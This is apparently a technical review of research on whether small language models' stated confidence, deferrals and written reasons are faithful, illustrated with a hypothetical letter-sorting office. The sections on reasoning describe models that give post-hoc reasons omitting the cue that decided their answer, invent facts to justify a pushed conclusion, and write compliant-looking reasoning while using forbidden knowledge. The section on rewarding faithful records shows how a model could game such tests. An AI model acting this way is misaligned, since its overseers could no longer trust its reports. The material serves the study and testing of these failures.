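In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and varied the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, up to 100 points. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above λ / (1 + λ), which is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, about 0.91 for 10 and 0.99 for 100.

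On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the ten models kept answering almost everything as the penalty grew. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, which was appropriate because the penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be right. The problem was how they decided whether to answer, and adding an instruction to use their confidence in that decision made almost no difference.

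The researchers also had a program apply the cost rule to each model's stated confidence. For penalties of 10 or more, this improved all ten models' scores. GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled by the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten averages were still below zero, the score for abstaining on every question. The program could correct the models' failure to account for the penalty, but not their overconfidence.

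Overconfidence can also hide the fact that a model's decisions don't depend on its stated confidence. Wang, Zhou and colleagues measured how often a model's decisions matched the cost rule, given its own confidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest agreement, 62%, but its average confidence was 0.85 and its ECE was 0.73. A model that is nearly certain of everything and always answers counts as consistent, so this measure is useful only alongside a calibration measure.

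*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) found that models can respond to penalties under some conditions. The study used recorded human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, films and offensive comments. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a human. The prompt usually included a simple rule's accuracy on such cases. GPT-5-mini passed half the cases to a human when that accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so when it was about 91%. Neither model size nor model family predicted the accuracy level at which a model passed on half its cases.

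They then told the models that acting on a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which puts the cutoff at 75%. These are the shares of decisions that followed the cost rule:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5, 9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No cost, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

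Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter Qwen on worked examples showing how to take the accuracy from the prompt and calculate the expected cost. The model then followed the rule in almost every case, including on the film data, which they had left out of the training. When they removed the accuracy from the prompt, it followed the rule in only about 84% of cases, because it made up a figure. The model had learned to apply the rule to a number it was given, but the experiment doesn't show that it can apply the rule to its own uncertainty.

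### Whether these results conflict

The studies agree where they measured the same thing. *Causal Evidence* found more abstention at low confidence in all four of its models, and You and colleagues found more requests for help at low confidence in all seven of theirs. Most of the apparent conflict comes from other things the researchers varied. A model can compare its confidence directly with an instructed cutoff of 80%, but it has to convert a price into a cutoff first, and models without reasoning often got that calculation wrong.

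Difficulty calculating the cutoff can't fully explain the models' behaviour. In one version of their task, You and colleagues supplied the expected score for consulting the expert, which is the cutoff itself. All seven models still asked more often when the first cost lowered that score. Reasoning helped in *Act or Escalate?*, but the reasoning models in the penalty experiments also kept answering. This may be because the prompts in *Act or Escalate?* contained the probability of being right, while the models in the penalty experiments had to use their own estimates. Consistent with this, the fine-tuned Qwen followed the cost rule less often when the prompt no longer contained that probability.

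For a developer, the evidence supports using a model's confidence as an input and leaving the price to a program.

Much of this evidence comes from models larger than the letter office would run. Researchers have tested steering only in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. The studies of instructed cutoffs, and of stated confidence as a sign of commitment, also used models with at least 27 billion parameters, where the sizes are public. The weak response to prices is better established in small models, since six of the seven models in the main help-seeking experiment had 14 billion parameters or fewer.

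None of these studies tested a small model already trained with a proper scoring rule to state its confidence. Such training might tie the shared internal state more closely to correctness, which would improve the deferrals as well as the stated confidence. Or it might change only the stated confidence. ConfTuner's loss, for example, acts on the confidence tokens and does not train the model to change what it writes in the deferral field. Contradictions between the two fields could then become more common after training, even though the stated confidence had improved.

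### A test for one's own model

An office can run the following tests on the 500 letters it uses to compare versions. The tests matter most if the model itself writes "unsure". The counts should exclude letters marked "unclear request" or "not entitled", because those reasons don't depend on confidence.

The first test is to run every letter twice, once with the full schema and once with a prompt and schema that lack the deferral field, and compare the stated confidence. If confidence is lower with the field present, mainly on the letters that the model then defers, the decision to defer is affecting the stated confidence. The developer should then use the confidence from the run without the field to test whether confidence predicts deferral. The calibration map should still come from records in the form that the office uses.

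Next, the developer varies the cost of an error stated in the prompt. Suppose a check by a clerk costs 1 and the clerk is always right. If a misdirected letter costs E, the model should defer when its confidence is below 1 − 1/E. Suppose the model's corrected confidence is 0.99 for 30 of 100 letters, 0.9 for 30, 0.7 for 25 and 0.4 for 15. Suppose also that it defers the same 22 letters whatever the value of E: 1 at 0.99, 3 at 0.9, 6 at 0.7 and 12 at 0.4.

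| Cost of a misdirected letter | Defer below | Deferrals under the rule | Model's deferrals | Wrongly kept | Wrongly deferred | Avoidable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never | 0 | 22 | 0 | 22 | 17 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 15 | 22 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 40 | 22 | 22 | 4 | 18 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 70 | 22 | 49 | 1 | 156 |

This model's deferrals follow its confidence, since it defers 80% of the letters at 0.4 and only 3% of those at 0.99, but they don't follow the price at all. A developer who tested only at a price of 2 would see small losses and might conclude that the model weighs costs sensibly. In the first row, help is a guaranteed loss because a check costs more than any mistake, so every deferral is an error however badly calibrated the model is.

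The avoidable cost weights each wrong decision by how far the stated confidence is from the cutoff. At a price of 5, the cutoff is 0.8, so keeping a letter at 0.4 confidence wastes 5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 2 units, while keeping one at 0.7 wastes 0.5. The developer should also state the same price in different words, such as a fee and a delay, and count the letters on which the decision changes.

A third test changes the written confidence. The program stops the model after the choice, inserts 0.4 where the model would have written 0.9, and lets it continue with the deferral field. If the model now defers letters that it kept before, the written number influences the deferral. If nothing changes, the deferral depends on something else. An office that runs the model itself can do this test, since it only requires control over the model's output. Unlike steering, the test doesn't change the internal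 state that precedes the number, so a negative result doesn't rule out that the same state causes both the number and the deferral.

The same method tests whether the confidence depends on the choice. For the tenant's letter, the program replaces the choice "local tax" with "benefits", then with "permits", and has the model write a new confidence each time. The lowest value on the office's scale is 0.2.

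| Inserted choice | Confidence that depends on the choice | Confidence that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| local tax | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| benefits | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| permits | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Only one unit can be right, so the three numbers in the last column can't all be probabilities of being right. A model that produces them has learned how hard the letter is and would give the same 0.6 to an absurd choice. That number is still useful for ranking letters for deferral, but it won't help the clerk spot a bad choice on an easy letter. The swap to "benefits" is the fairer test because that unit is already among the listed options. Swapping in "permits" produces a record unlike any in training, and an odd confidence there may only reflect the unfamiliar record.

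Finally, the office counts contradictions in its ordinary records. A contradiction is a "no" with confidence below the cutoff or an "unsure" with confidence at or above it. The office should then grade the contradictory letters to find out which field better predicted whether the model was right. Suppose the model marked 40 letters "unsure" at a confidence of 0.9. If it sorted 36 of them correctly, matching its stated confidence, the "unsure" added no information and the program can ignore it. If it sorted only 24 correctly, the "unsure" reflected a risk that the confidence did not, and the program should keep sending such letters to the clerk until the developer has retrained the model's confidence.

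## Testing whether the stated options and reasons led to the choice

The office can check the model's choice and confidence against each letter's final outcome, but it can't check the stated options and reasons this way. For example, the model could base its choice for the tenant's letter on a tax reference number at the top, but record two other sensible reasons. Its accuracy and calibration scores would be the same as if those reasons had led to the choice.

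A tester has to find out whether the written options and reasons influenced the choice, and whether they mention what influenced it. A model may follow its own written reasons but leave out the reference number that led it to write them. It may also accurately describe a decision it had already made, in which case deleting the description would not change the decision.

Most of the experiments concern chain of thought, the free-text reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The options field is a short, structured version of that reasoning, so the results are a guide to what an office should expect, but the exact rates won't be the same.

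### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested how early a model settles on its answer. They gave five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters questions with two possible answers, and recorded each model's internal state just before it began to reason. From half of the questions they computed the average state before a final "yes" and the average state before a final "no". They then predicted the answers to the other half from how closely each state pointed from the "no" average towards the "yes" average. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5:

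| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC of the early prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 75.2% | 87.0% | 1.00 |
| Judging social behaviour | 87.0% | 86.4% | 1.00 |
| Judging sentences about sport | 79.6% | 87.0% | 0.96 |
| Logical deduction | 78.4% | 88.6% | 0.78 |

The early prediction was almost perfect on the first two tasks in all five models. It reached only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, probably because the models worked out more of the answer as they wrote.

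In the anachronism test, accuracy was 12 points higher with reasoning, but the final answer was already predictable before the model had written any reasoning. The gain may have come from the worked examples in the prompt, which contained reasoning in one condition and only answers in the other. So a rise in accuracy after a developer adds an options field doesn't prove that the options influence the choice.

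Cox and colleagues also pushed the model's internal state towards the opposite answer while it was writing. This changed answers more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. Sometimes the model invented facts to fit its new answer. For example, when pushed towards calling a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible, it wrote that he is a basketball player. In other cases it stated true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. The push continued throughout the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't prove that the earlier state alone determined the answer. It does show that small models can justify a conclusion with reasons that didn't lead them to it.

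Sorting letters by topic is probably more like judging social behaviour than like logical deduction, so the office's model has probably largely settled its choice before it writes the first option. Written steps are more likely to affect the choice when the model has to apply a rule, such as the 30-day limit on discount claims.

### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Researchers can test influence directly by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with dots. In a 175-billion-parameter model, the reasoning changed the answer to more than 60% of algebra problems, but to fewer than 10% of the questions in three science sets. Rewording made little difference, so the exact wording apparently carried no hidden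 information that helped the model answer.

On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model was more likely than the 175-billion-parameter model to change its answer after reasoning. However, models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from reasoning.

Newer small models depend on their reasoning to very different degrees. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared answers before and after reasoning in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly on commonsense and analytical questions. Models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. The models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning also started out less certain, so they had more left to work out.

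How much the stated reasoning affects the answer also depends on the task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed individual steps from the reasoning. In models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, removing a step changed the answer in 8% of cases for sentiment classification and 55% for grade-school mathematics. On sentiment, one step alone was enough to recover the answer 76% of the time. Sorting letters is closer to classifying sentiment than to solving mathematics problems.

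Editing tests are hard to interpret because a model may follow reasoning supplied by someone else even when it doesn't need any to reach its answer. In the experiments by Cox and colleagues, replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of 20 pairings of model and task, but a misleading replacement changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models distilled from R1. They performed fairly well when the end of their reasoning was missing, but often copied a wrong final value that the researchers had inserted.

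An unchanged answer can also be a good sign. As Cox and colleagues point out, a model that receives reasoning with a mistake in it must either follow the mistake or give the right answer despite it. Most users would prefer the right answer, but in an editing test that answer counts as evidence that the model ignores its reasoning.

### Planting a cue

One way to test whether a model's reasoning mentions what influenced its answer is to plant a cue in the prompt. Lanham and colleagues describe an early version by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who put biased examples into the prompt. The models' answers followed the bias, but their explanations gave other reasons. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that reasoning models can also leave out a hint that decided their answer.

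Lewis-Lim and colleagues used two cues: a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, and an answer field in the question's metadata. They looked only at questions where the cue changed the model's answer to the suggested one. The reasoning passed if it acknowledged the cue as a reason for the answer, but not if it merely mentioned the cue.

In the two smaller distilled models, reasoning that never acknowledged the cue often still raised the probability of the suggested answer as it went along. In the models trained by reinforcement learning, the suggested answer was likely from the start and stayed so, even when the reasoning acknowledged the cue. The distilled models would therefore do better here on a test of whether the reasoning influences the answer, but worse on a test of whether it discloses the cue.

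When a hint influences a model's answer, the model sometimes acknowledges it only in the thinking text, which the user may not read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. The hint was acknowledged only in the thinking text in 55.4% of cases, only in the visible answer in 0.5%, in neither place in 11.8%, and in both in the remaining third or so. A decision record corresponds to the visible answer, so the office should also search any thinking text stored with the record.

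Reasoning text that appears to follow an instruction doesn't guarantee that the model followed it. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) asked models to make forecasts as if they knew nothing after a certain date. The models tuned for reasoning wrote the most compliant-looking reasoning but showed the strongest signs of using the forbidden knowledge.

The office might have the model review its own reasoning afterwards, but this can raise many false alarms or miss most errors. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) collected clearly illogical steps that models had taken without acknowledging them. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed its own answers in a separate session, it flagged all 13 with a confirmed error of this kind, but it also flagged 40 others. Qwen 72B found only 3 of its 10, and a much smaller model would probably do no better.

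*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that stated reasoning can be faithful even if it fails a cue test by not naming the hint. The paper replaces such reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, it depended on the reasoning, so the reasoning counts as faithful by this second measure.

The objection is partly right about decision records, since a reason of at most 80 characters can't name everything that mattered. But reasoning like that of the smaller distilled models could pass the dots test without mentioning the cue. The clerk uses the stated reason to decide where to look in the letter, so she needs to know more than that the model's text had some effect on its choice.

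### Asking a model how it decides

Models can report some of what drives their choices. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people. One person was buying a flat and cared about five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, and the training data included the choices but not the weights. The researchers then estimated the weights from each model's new choices and separately asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute.

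The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the fine-tuning, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the weights originally assigned to half of the people, and the correlation for the other half rose to about 0.75. The best result they cite for humans is about 0.80. The training also raised the correlations for decisions where the models used their own preferences, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

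In these reports, the models described a general policy without making a particular decision. A letter-sorting model could correctly report that it gives reference numbers a high weight and still state a false reason for its choice on the tenant's letter. The study also leaves open whether the models introspect or whether learning the preferences separately taught them to describe those preferences correctly.

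Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing individual decisions in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and checked whether it changed the answer of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. They then trained a copy of Qwen3 to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. The copy got both parts right in 83.4% of cases. A Llama model of the same size, trained to make the same predictions about Qwen3, did so in 58.1%. This suggests that a model can use information about itself that other models lack.

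Without this training, Qwen3 got only 8.9% right. It predicted a change in 8.6% of cases, although the hint changed the answer in about half. An office that asks its model "Did the reference number influence you?" can expect a "no" whether or not it did.

But the office has little need to ask a trained copy, because it can delete the reference number and run the model again with about the same amount of computing. With randomness switched off, the second run shows the exact effect of the deletion. The trained copy's report would be more useful for influences that are hard to remove from a letter, such as its tone.

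### Option names against definitions

A typed decision model writes no reasons, but its user defines each option and expects the model to apply the definitions. Suppose the office defines "benefits" as "rent support and council tax reductions". A letter asking for a council tax reduction then belongs under "benefits", even though the name "local tax" looks like a closer match.

*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) tested whether such models follow an option's name or its definition, varying each separately on three public classification tasks. The table compares a version of Laya with VON, another open typed model of about the same size. In the last row, each option has another option's name, and the definition determines the right answer.

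| What the model receives | Laya accuracy | VON accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Names and definitions | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Names only | 85.6% | 51.0% |
| Definitions, with A and B as names | 79.7% | 85.1% |
| Neither | 56.9% | 51.0% |
| Definitions under the wrong names | 13.6% | 85.1% |

Laya can use the definitions, as the third row shows, but it mostly ignores them when there is a meaningful name. When names and definitions matched, its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81. When they conflicted, the AUROC fell to 0.24, which means that its wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than its right ones. A confidence cutoff would then be more likely to keep a wrong answer than a right one. Temperature scaling wouldn't help, because it doesn't change the order of the confidence values. Average confidence fell only from 0.40 to 0.34, a drop that an office could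 easily overlook.

The cause is a single expression in the code. Laya's input contains each option's name followed by its definition, while VON's contains only the definition. When Azizi and colleagues removed the names from Laya's input, the names stopped affecting its answers. When they added names to VON's input, its accuracy with wrong names fell from 85.1% to 22.8%. Ordinary language models that score the option names have the same weakness, so an office that reads its choice from a decoder should test for it too.

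*Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model's decision changes when two options swap names. When the names were "yes" and "no", swapping them changed which definition Laya picked in 76.9% of cases, compared with 6.5% for "0" and "1". For the commercial model Jev, the figures were 32.5% and 2.1%. Random strings such as "xg6a6" did about as well as neutral names.

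Renaming every option to a letter sometimes fixes this problem, but it can also lower accuracy. On support tickets where only the definitions contained the rule, replacing "escalate" and "hold" with "A" and "B" raised Laya's accuracy from 74.2% to 89.3%. But on questions with 3 to 16 options, Sun and colleagues found that using letters reduced it from 56.4% to 27.8%. The office should test both unit names and letter labels on its own correspondence before it drops the names.

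The typed models also ignored negation. When Azizi and colleagues put "Is it false that" in front of yes-or-no questions, all four models returned nearly the same probability as before, so most right answers became wrong. VON did no better than the others. The office should phrase its questions positively, as in "Is this letter an appeal?"

Explanations can also come from outside the model, such as from a program that deletes words and measures how the probabilities change. Brom found that a typed model's confidence is a poor guide to which of these explanations are faithful, with a correlation of at most 0.38 in either direction. He also found that an explanation of why the model preferred one option to another holds only for the set of options it was computed on. If the office adds a fifth unit, it has to recompute these explanations.

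### Testing the office's own records

The office can run similar tests on the 500 letters it uses to compare versions, with randomness switched off except where the test needs it. Each edit needs a control edit that shouldn't affect the choice, because small models sometimes react to any change.

The options list comes first. The program stops the model just before the choice, edits the list and lets the model continue. Suppose 200 of the letters have two listed units, and the edits give these results:

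| Edit to the list | Choices that change |
|---|---|
| Reasons reworded with the same meaning (control) | 3 |
| Runner-up deleted | 2 |
| Reasons exchanged between the two units | 9 |
| Chosen unit deleted | 188 |

The last row is weaker evidence that the list matters than it appears, because the choice was always on the list in training and the model may simply be following that format. The third row is more informative. Exchanging the reasons hardly affects the choice, so the model either doesn't use them or discards them after checking them against the letter. To tell these apart, the developer can hide the letter from the model after it has written the list. If the exchanged reasons now change many choices, the model can use reasons but normally relies on the letter.

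Deleting the runner-up from the list of options shouldn't change a sensible choice, so the developer should check whether the confidence changes. For the tenant's letter, deleting "benefits" might raise it from 0.6 to 0.9. That would mean the confidence depends on the list, and the model will be overconfident whenever it leaves out a serious alternative. If the confidence stays at 0.6, the model bases it on something else, probably the letter itself.

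When the office supplies the options, the program runs each letter again with the units in a different order, then with neutral names and the same definitions, and counts how many choices change. Neither test needs graded letters, and encoders whose answers cannot depend on the order need only the renaming test. If the choice changes, the model is responding to something that no reason in the record mentions. A model can pass both tests and still be unable to do the task, for example if it always chooses the housing unit.

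An office that must keep meaningful names can run every letter under two sets of names and defer any letter where the two choices differ. On the support tickets, this flagged 19% of Laya's decisions and raised accuracy on the rest from 74.2% to 89.2%.

Resampling tests whether the list of options is complete. The office takes 300 letters for which the model listed a single unit and runs the model on each one eight more times, with some randomness. If the model chooses another unit at least once for 90 of these letters, the clerk should not treat a single listed option as a sign that a letter is easy. If hardly any other unit appears, the list predicts well what the model might choose, but the model may still have settled on its choice before writing the list.

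For the planted cue, the office takes 200 letters that the model correctly sends to benefits and adds a tax reference number at the top of each. As a control, it adds a telephone number to the same letters instead. Suppose the model sends 30 letters to local tax when they have the reference number and 4 when they have the telephone number. About 26 of the 30 changes are then due to the number being a tax reference. If the reference number appears in only 3 of the 30 records, at least 23 records leave out what changed the choice.

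If the cue doesn't change the model's choice for any letter in the test, the office can be 95% confident that it would change the choice for fewer than about 1.5% of such letters. Cue tests can show that records are unfaithful, but a pass is evidence only about the cue tested, not about others such as letterheads, postcodes or foreign names. Clerks who have seen the model's mistakes are good people to ask for more cues to test.

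### Rewarding faithful records

Once the office has such tests, it could reward the model for passing them, but this is risky if the reward depends only on the test result. Suppose the model earns a point whenever deleting the chosen unit from its list changes the choice. It can earn the point every time by settling on a unit as it reads the letter, listing only that unit and copying it into the choice field. The stated choice then depends on the list, but the model still wrote the list to fit a unit it had already picked.

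Rewarding the model for mentioning a planted cue has a similar flaw, because the model may learn to mention every reference number, including those that made no difference. The training letters should therefore include many where the cue is present but has no effect. The developer could also add a field where the model states the probability that its choice would change without the number, then run the letter again with the number removed. Scoring the stated probability with a Brier score would penalize a model that always gives a high one.

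Some evidence suggests that this kind of training can work. Li and colleagues trained a model on measured influences, and it predicted them well in new cases. Plunkett and colleagues also got better reports in new cases, although they trained their models on the weights they had tried to instil, not on weights measured from the models' choices. Neither study trained a model to write faithful reasons inside a decision record. Li and colleagues also kept the original model fixed and trained a copy to explain it. If the office trained the sorting model itself, the training could change how the model sorts letters, and the measured influences would then go out of date, just as confidence labels do.

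Plunkett and colleagues mention a wider concern that training a model directly on its reasoning could teach it to deceive. A small sorting model is more likely to learn to write whatever passes the test. The developer can check for this by leaving some kinds of cue out of training and testing the model on them. If the model learns to report the influence of reference numbers and letterheads, but not of postcodes that were left out of training, it has learned a list of cues rather than how to report its own decisions.

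Another approach is to design the system so that its choice depends on the stated evidence. Lanham and colleagues cite earlier systems in which a model first selects statements from a text and then, in a separate call, draws its conclusion from those statements alone. In the letter office, one call would copy up to three sentences from the letter, and a second call would see only those sentences and choose the unit. The reference number could then not affect the second call directly. It could still influence which sentences the first call copies, and Lanham and colleagues warn that such methods don't rule out selecting evidence to fit a conclusion. The second call also can't use anything the first one missed, so the office should compare the two-call version's accuracy with the ordinary record's before adopting it.

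## What happens after the case is handed over

When the small model defers a letter, the office pays for a second decision. This is worth the money only if the second decision is right more often than the model's own choice would have been. For example, a model that can sort 81% of 1,000 letters correctly might defer the 300 with the lowest confidence, of which it would have got 180 (60%) right. A fallback that gets 90% of the 300 right makes 270 correct decisions, 90 more than the small model, while one that gets 65% right makes 195, or 15 more. At the prices in the office's cost rule, 15 fewer errors save 150 units, which is what 300 calls to the larger model cost.

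The gain also depends on how well the confidence scores identify the letters the small model gets wrong. If the office deferred 300 letters at random, the small model would have got 243 of them (81%) right. A fallback with 90% accuracy on these letters would add only 27 correct decisions, and one with 65% accuracy would lose 48.

### Deferring by confidence or at random

In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026) measured both effects in the computer game Doom. Small models chose the next command, such as attacking an enemy or opening a door, from a text description of the game, and a rule-based program supplied the right answers. Bailo then gave the least confident 30% of 600 decisions to a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, which reasoned before answering and got 69% right on its own.

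| Model that decides first | AUROC | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with 30% deferred | Gain over random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 0.89 | 56% | 75% | +15 points |
| Laya, fine-tuned on Doom | 0.87 | 59% | 72% | +11 points |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 0.77 | 59% | 67% | +5 points |
| Kev, 9B | 0.61 | 60% | 62% | −1 point |
| Strands Decider, 2B | 0.60 | 59% | 60% | −2 points |
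| doomGemma, fine-tuned on Doom | 0.86 | 86% | 84% | +3 points |

The first five models are about equally accurate, but only the three with informative confidence benefit from using it to choose which cases to defer. The last model, doomGemma, also has informative confidence, but it is more accurate than the reasoning model, so deferring to that model lowers accuracy, though less than deferring at random would.

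The base Laya's confidence was only crudely informative. The model got 98% of the fights right and none of the exits, and its confidence was high in fights and low at exits. Within a single kind of situation, its confidence distinguished right choices from wrong ones about as well as chance (AUROC 0.52). If the letter office's model had this pattern, sending a clerk every letter of the kind it handles badly would work about as well as using a confidence cutoff.

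Bailo also checked how much of the result came from choosing the best model and deferral rate on the test questions. When he chose them on half the games and measured on the other half, the gain over random deferral was 13 points. The advantage over using only the better of the two models was 5 points, with an interval from −12 to +11. The small model did reliably reduce the number of calls to the larger one.

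In live play, the game continued while the reasoning model worked, and in most versions its plans were based on a view of the game that was typically 9 to 29 seconds old. As a control, Bailo replaced the reasoning with a fixed command to explore. The player covered as much of the map and opened as many doors as with the reasoning model. It died more often, but with three games per version, that difference may be due to chance. When an office tests a fallback, it should include a similar control, such as a fixed rule that sends every uncertain letter about money to benefits. If the larger model does no better than the rule, the office doesn't need it.

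### Where a stronger model helps

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used Jev to decide which of two answers was better and passed its uncertain verdicts to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They set the cutoffs for uncertainty before testing.

| Pairs of answers | Jev alone | Jev, then GPT-6 | GPT-6 alone | Deferred | Cost against GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, ordinary preferences | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
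| JudgeBench, difficult correctness | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| PPE, correctness | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, Claude split | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

On RewardBench, Jev and GPT-6 together were more accurate than GPT-6 alone because they made different mistakes and Jev's confidence was low for most of its own. In the last row, deferral raised accuracy by almost 24 points, but Jev deferred so often that the combination cost only 9% less than GPT-6 alone. GPT-6 was the most expensive fallback, but on a larger set of judgments GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly more accurate at half the price.

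Jev's confidence was less useful when the worse answer was more elaborately written. Its AUROC was 0.76 on such pairs, compared with 0.84 when both answers had the same style. With a cutoff of 0.9, the combination was one point less accurate than GPT-6. It matched GPT-6 only at a cutoff of 0.99, which deferred 76% of the pairs. In the letter office, a fluent advice-centre letter that names the wrong unit might mislead the model in the same way.

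Deferral did not help when the models had to spot invented claims in general answers without a reference text. Jev's AUROC was 0.498, so its confidence predicted its errors no better than chance. GPT-5.4, the stronger model in that test, judged 56.0% of the answers correctly, compared with 53.5% for Jev.

### When the missing fact is in neither model

*LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) describes an assistant for sales quotes that runs on one desktop computer. Ordinary code calculates the prices, and fixed rules send some cases straight to a manager. For the others, a fast model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time, decides whether to commit to the quote and whether to involve the manager. A slower 27-billion-parameter model reasons about the uncertain cases, and a salesperson takes any that remain uncertain. Of 1,512 simulated decisions, the fixed rules sent 42.5%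 to the manager, the models settled 38.0%, and 19.5% went to the salesperson.

The slower model hardly changed any decisions. In a test on 30 sales episodes, it agreed with the fast model on all 53 decisions that the fast model had been confident enough to take. This supports those decisions, but the slower model was meant to help with the uncertain ones. Over the full test, it settled only 1.5% of the decisions about committing. It reasoned for about 29 seconds per case and then usually left the decision to the salesperson. Whether a commitment was right depended on the next day's costs, which neither model could know. Liu and Du suggest no longer sending decisions to the slower model and using it only to write texts for people.

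A larger model can't help with "Please send me the form" for the same reason, but a clerk who can open the tenant's file may see that she applied for a parking permit last week. So the office should check what information each fallback can see, as well as how accurate it is in general.

### Errors that both models make

The gain from using a fallback is the number of wrong choices it corrects minus the number of right choices it replaces with wrong ones. The small model is wrong on 120 of the 300 deferred letters. The fallback with 90% accuracy might correct 100 of these errors and introduce 10 new ones, while the one with 65% accuracy might correct 30 and introduce 15. The weaker fallback would then leave 90 of the original errors uncorrected, many of them perhaps because it makes the same mistake as the small model.

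Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured how often language models repeat another model's errors when grading texts against written criteria. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets and compared them with the verdicts of three inexpensive language models on the same items. In 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), the language model gave the same wrong answer as Jev. If the errors had been independent, the expected share would have been 50.3%. For Decider, an open typed model from Perplexity, the share was 86.5%, against an expected 47.9%.

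As a result, combining the models added little accuracy. With cutoffs chosen on separate data, Jev followed by one of the three language models beat the best single judge by at most 1.5 points. With more expensive models from the same vendors, the gain was at most 1.7 points. But on seven of the nine datasets in the main test, Jev with a fallback matched the best language model for less than half its price.

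A fallback can also be weaker than the model it is meant to help. Decider got 47.1% of the judgments on learners' essays right, while the best of the three language models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, got 29.8% right. On the judgments that Decider got wrong, Gemini was right only 9.4% of the time.

Li and colleagues found far fewer shared errors than Rao and Callison-Burch did. GPT-6 repeated only 15 of Jev's 75 errors on JudgeBench. The two results are compatible because Rao and Callison-Burch looked at Jev's most confident errors, while the 75 include all its errors on that dataset. Li and colleagues also found that Jev and GPT-6 were right or wrong together on all but 2 of the 2,332 items where Jev's confidence was 1. The tasks also differ. A model can solve a mathematics problem by reasoning, but not work out an unwritten grading convention. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that such conventions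 explain part of their result. The human raters had disagreed on 62 of the 72 confident errors with several ratings.

Reasoning can make the fallback model's errors less like the small model's. In Bailo's experiment, the small models tended to choose to collect an item when they should have done something else. The same mistake made up 97% of the errors of the fallback, Qwen3.6, without reasoning and 73% with it. When the base Laya deferred to Qwen3.6, the gain over random deferral was 7 points without reasoning and 15 with it.

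If both models confidently send letters about council tax reductions to local tax, deferral can't correct the error, because the small model won't defer the letters and the larger one would make the same mistake if it did. Stating in both prompts that these letters go to benefits costs less than using a stronger fallback and is more likely to work.

### A person as the last stage

Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, put a person behind two language models. In their main experiment, these were Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The program estimates the probability that an answer is right, and also how uncertain that estimate is. It then proceeds as follows:

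1. The 1-billion-parameter model answers. If the estimate is too uncertain, the question goes to the person.
2. Otherwise, the answer stands if its probability of being right is above a cutoff.
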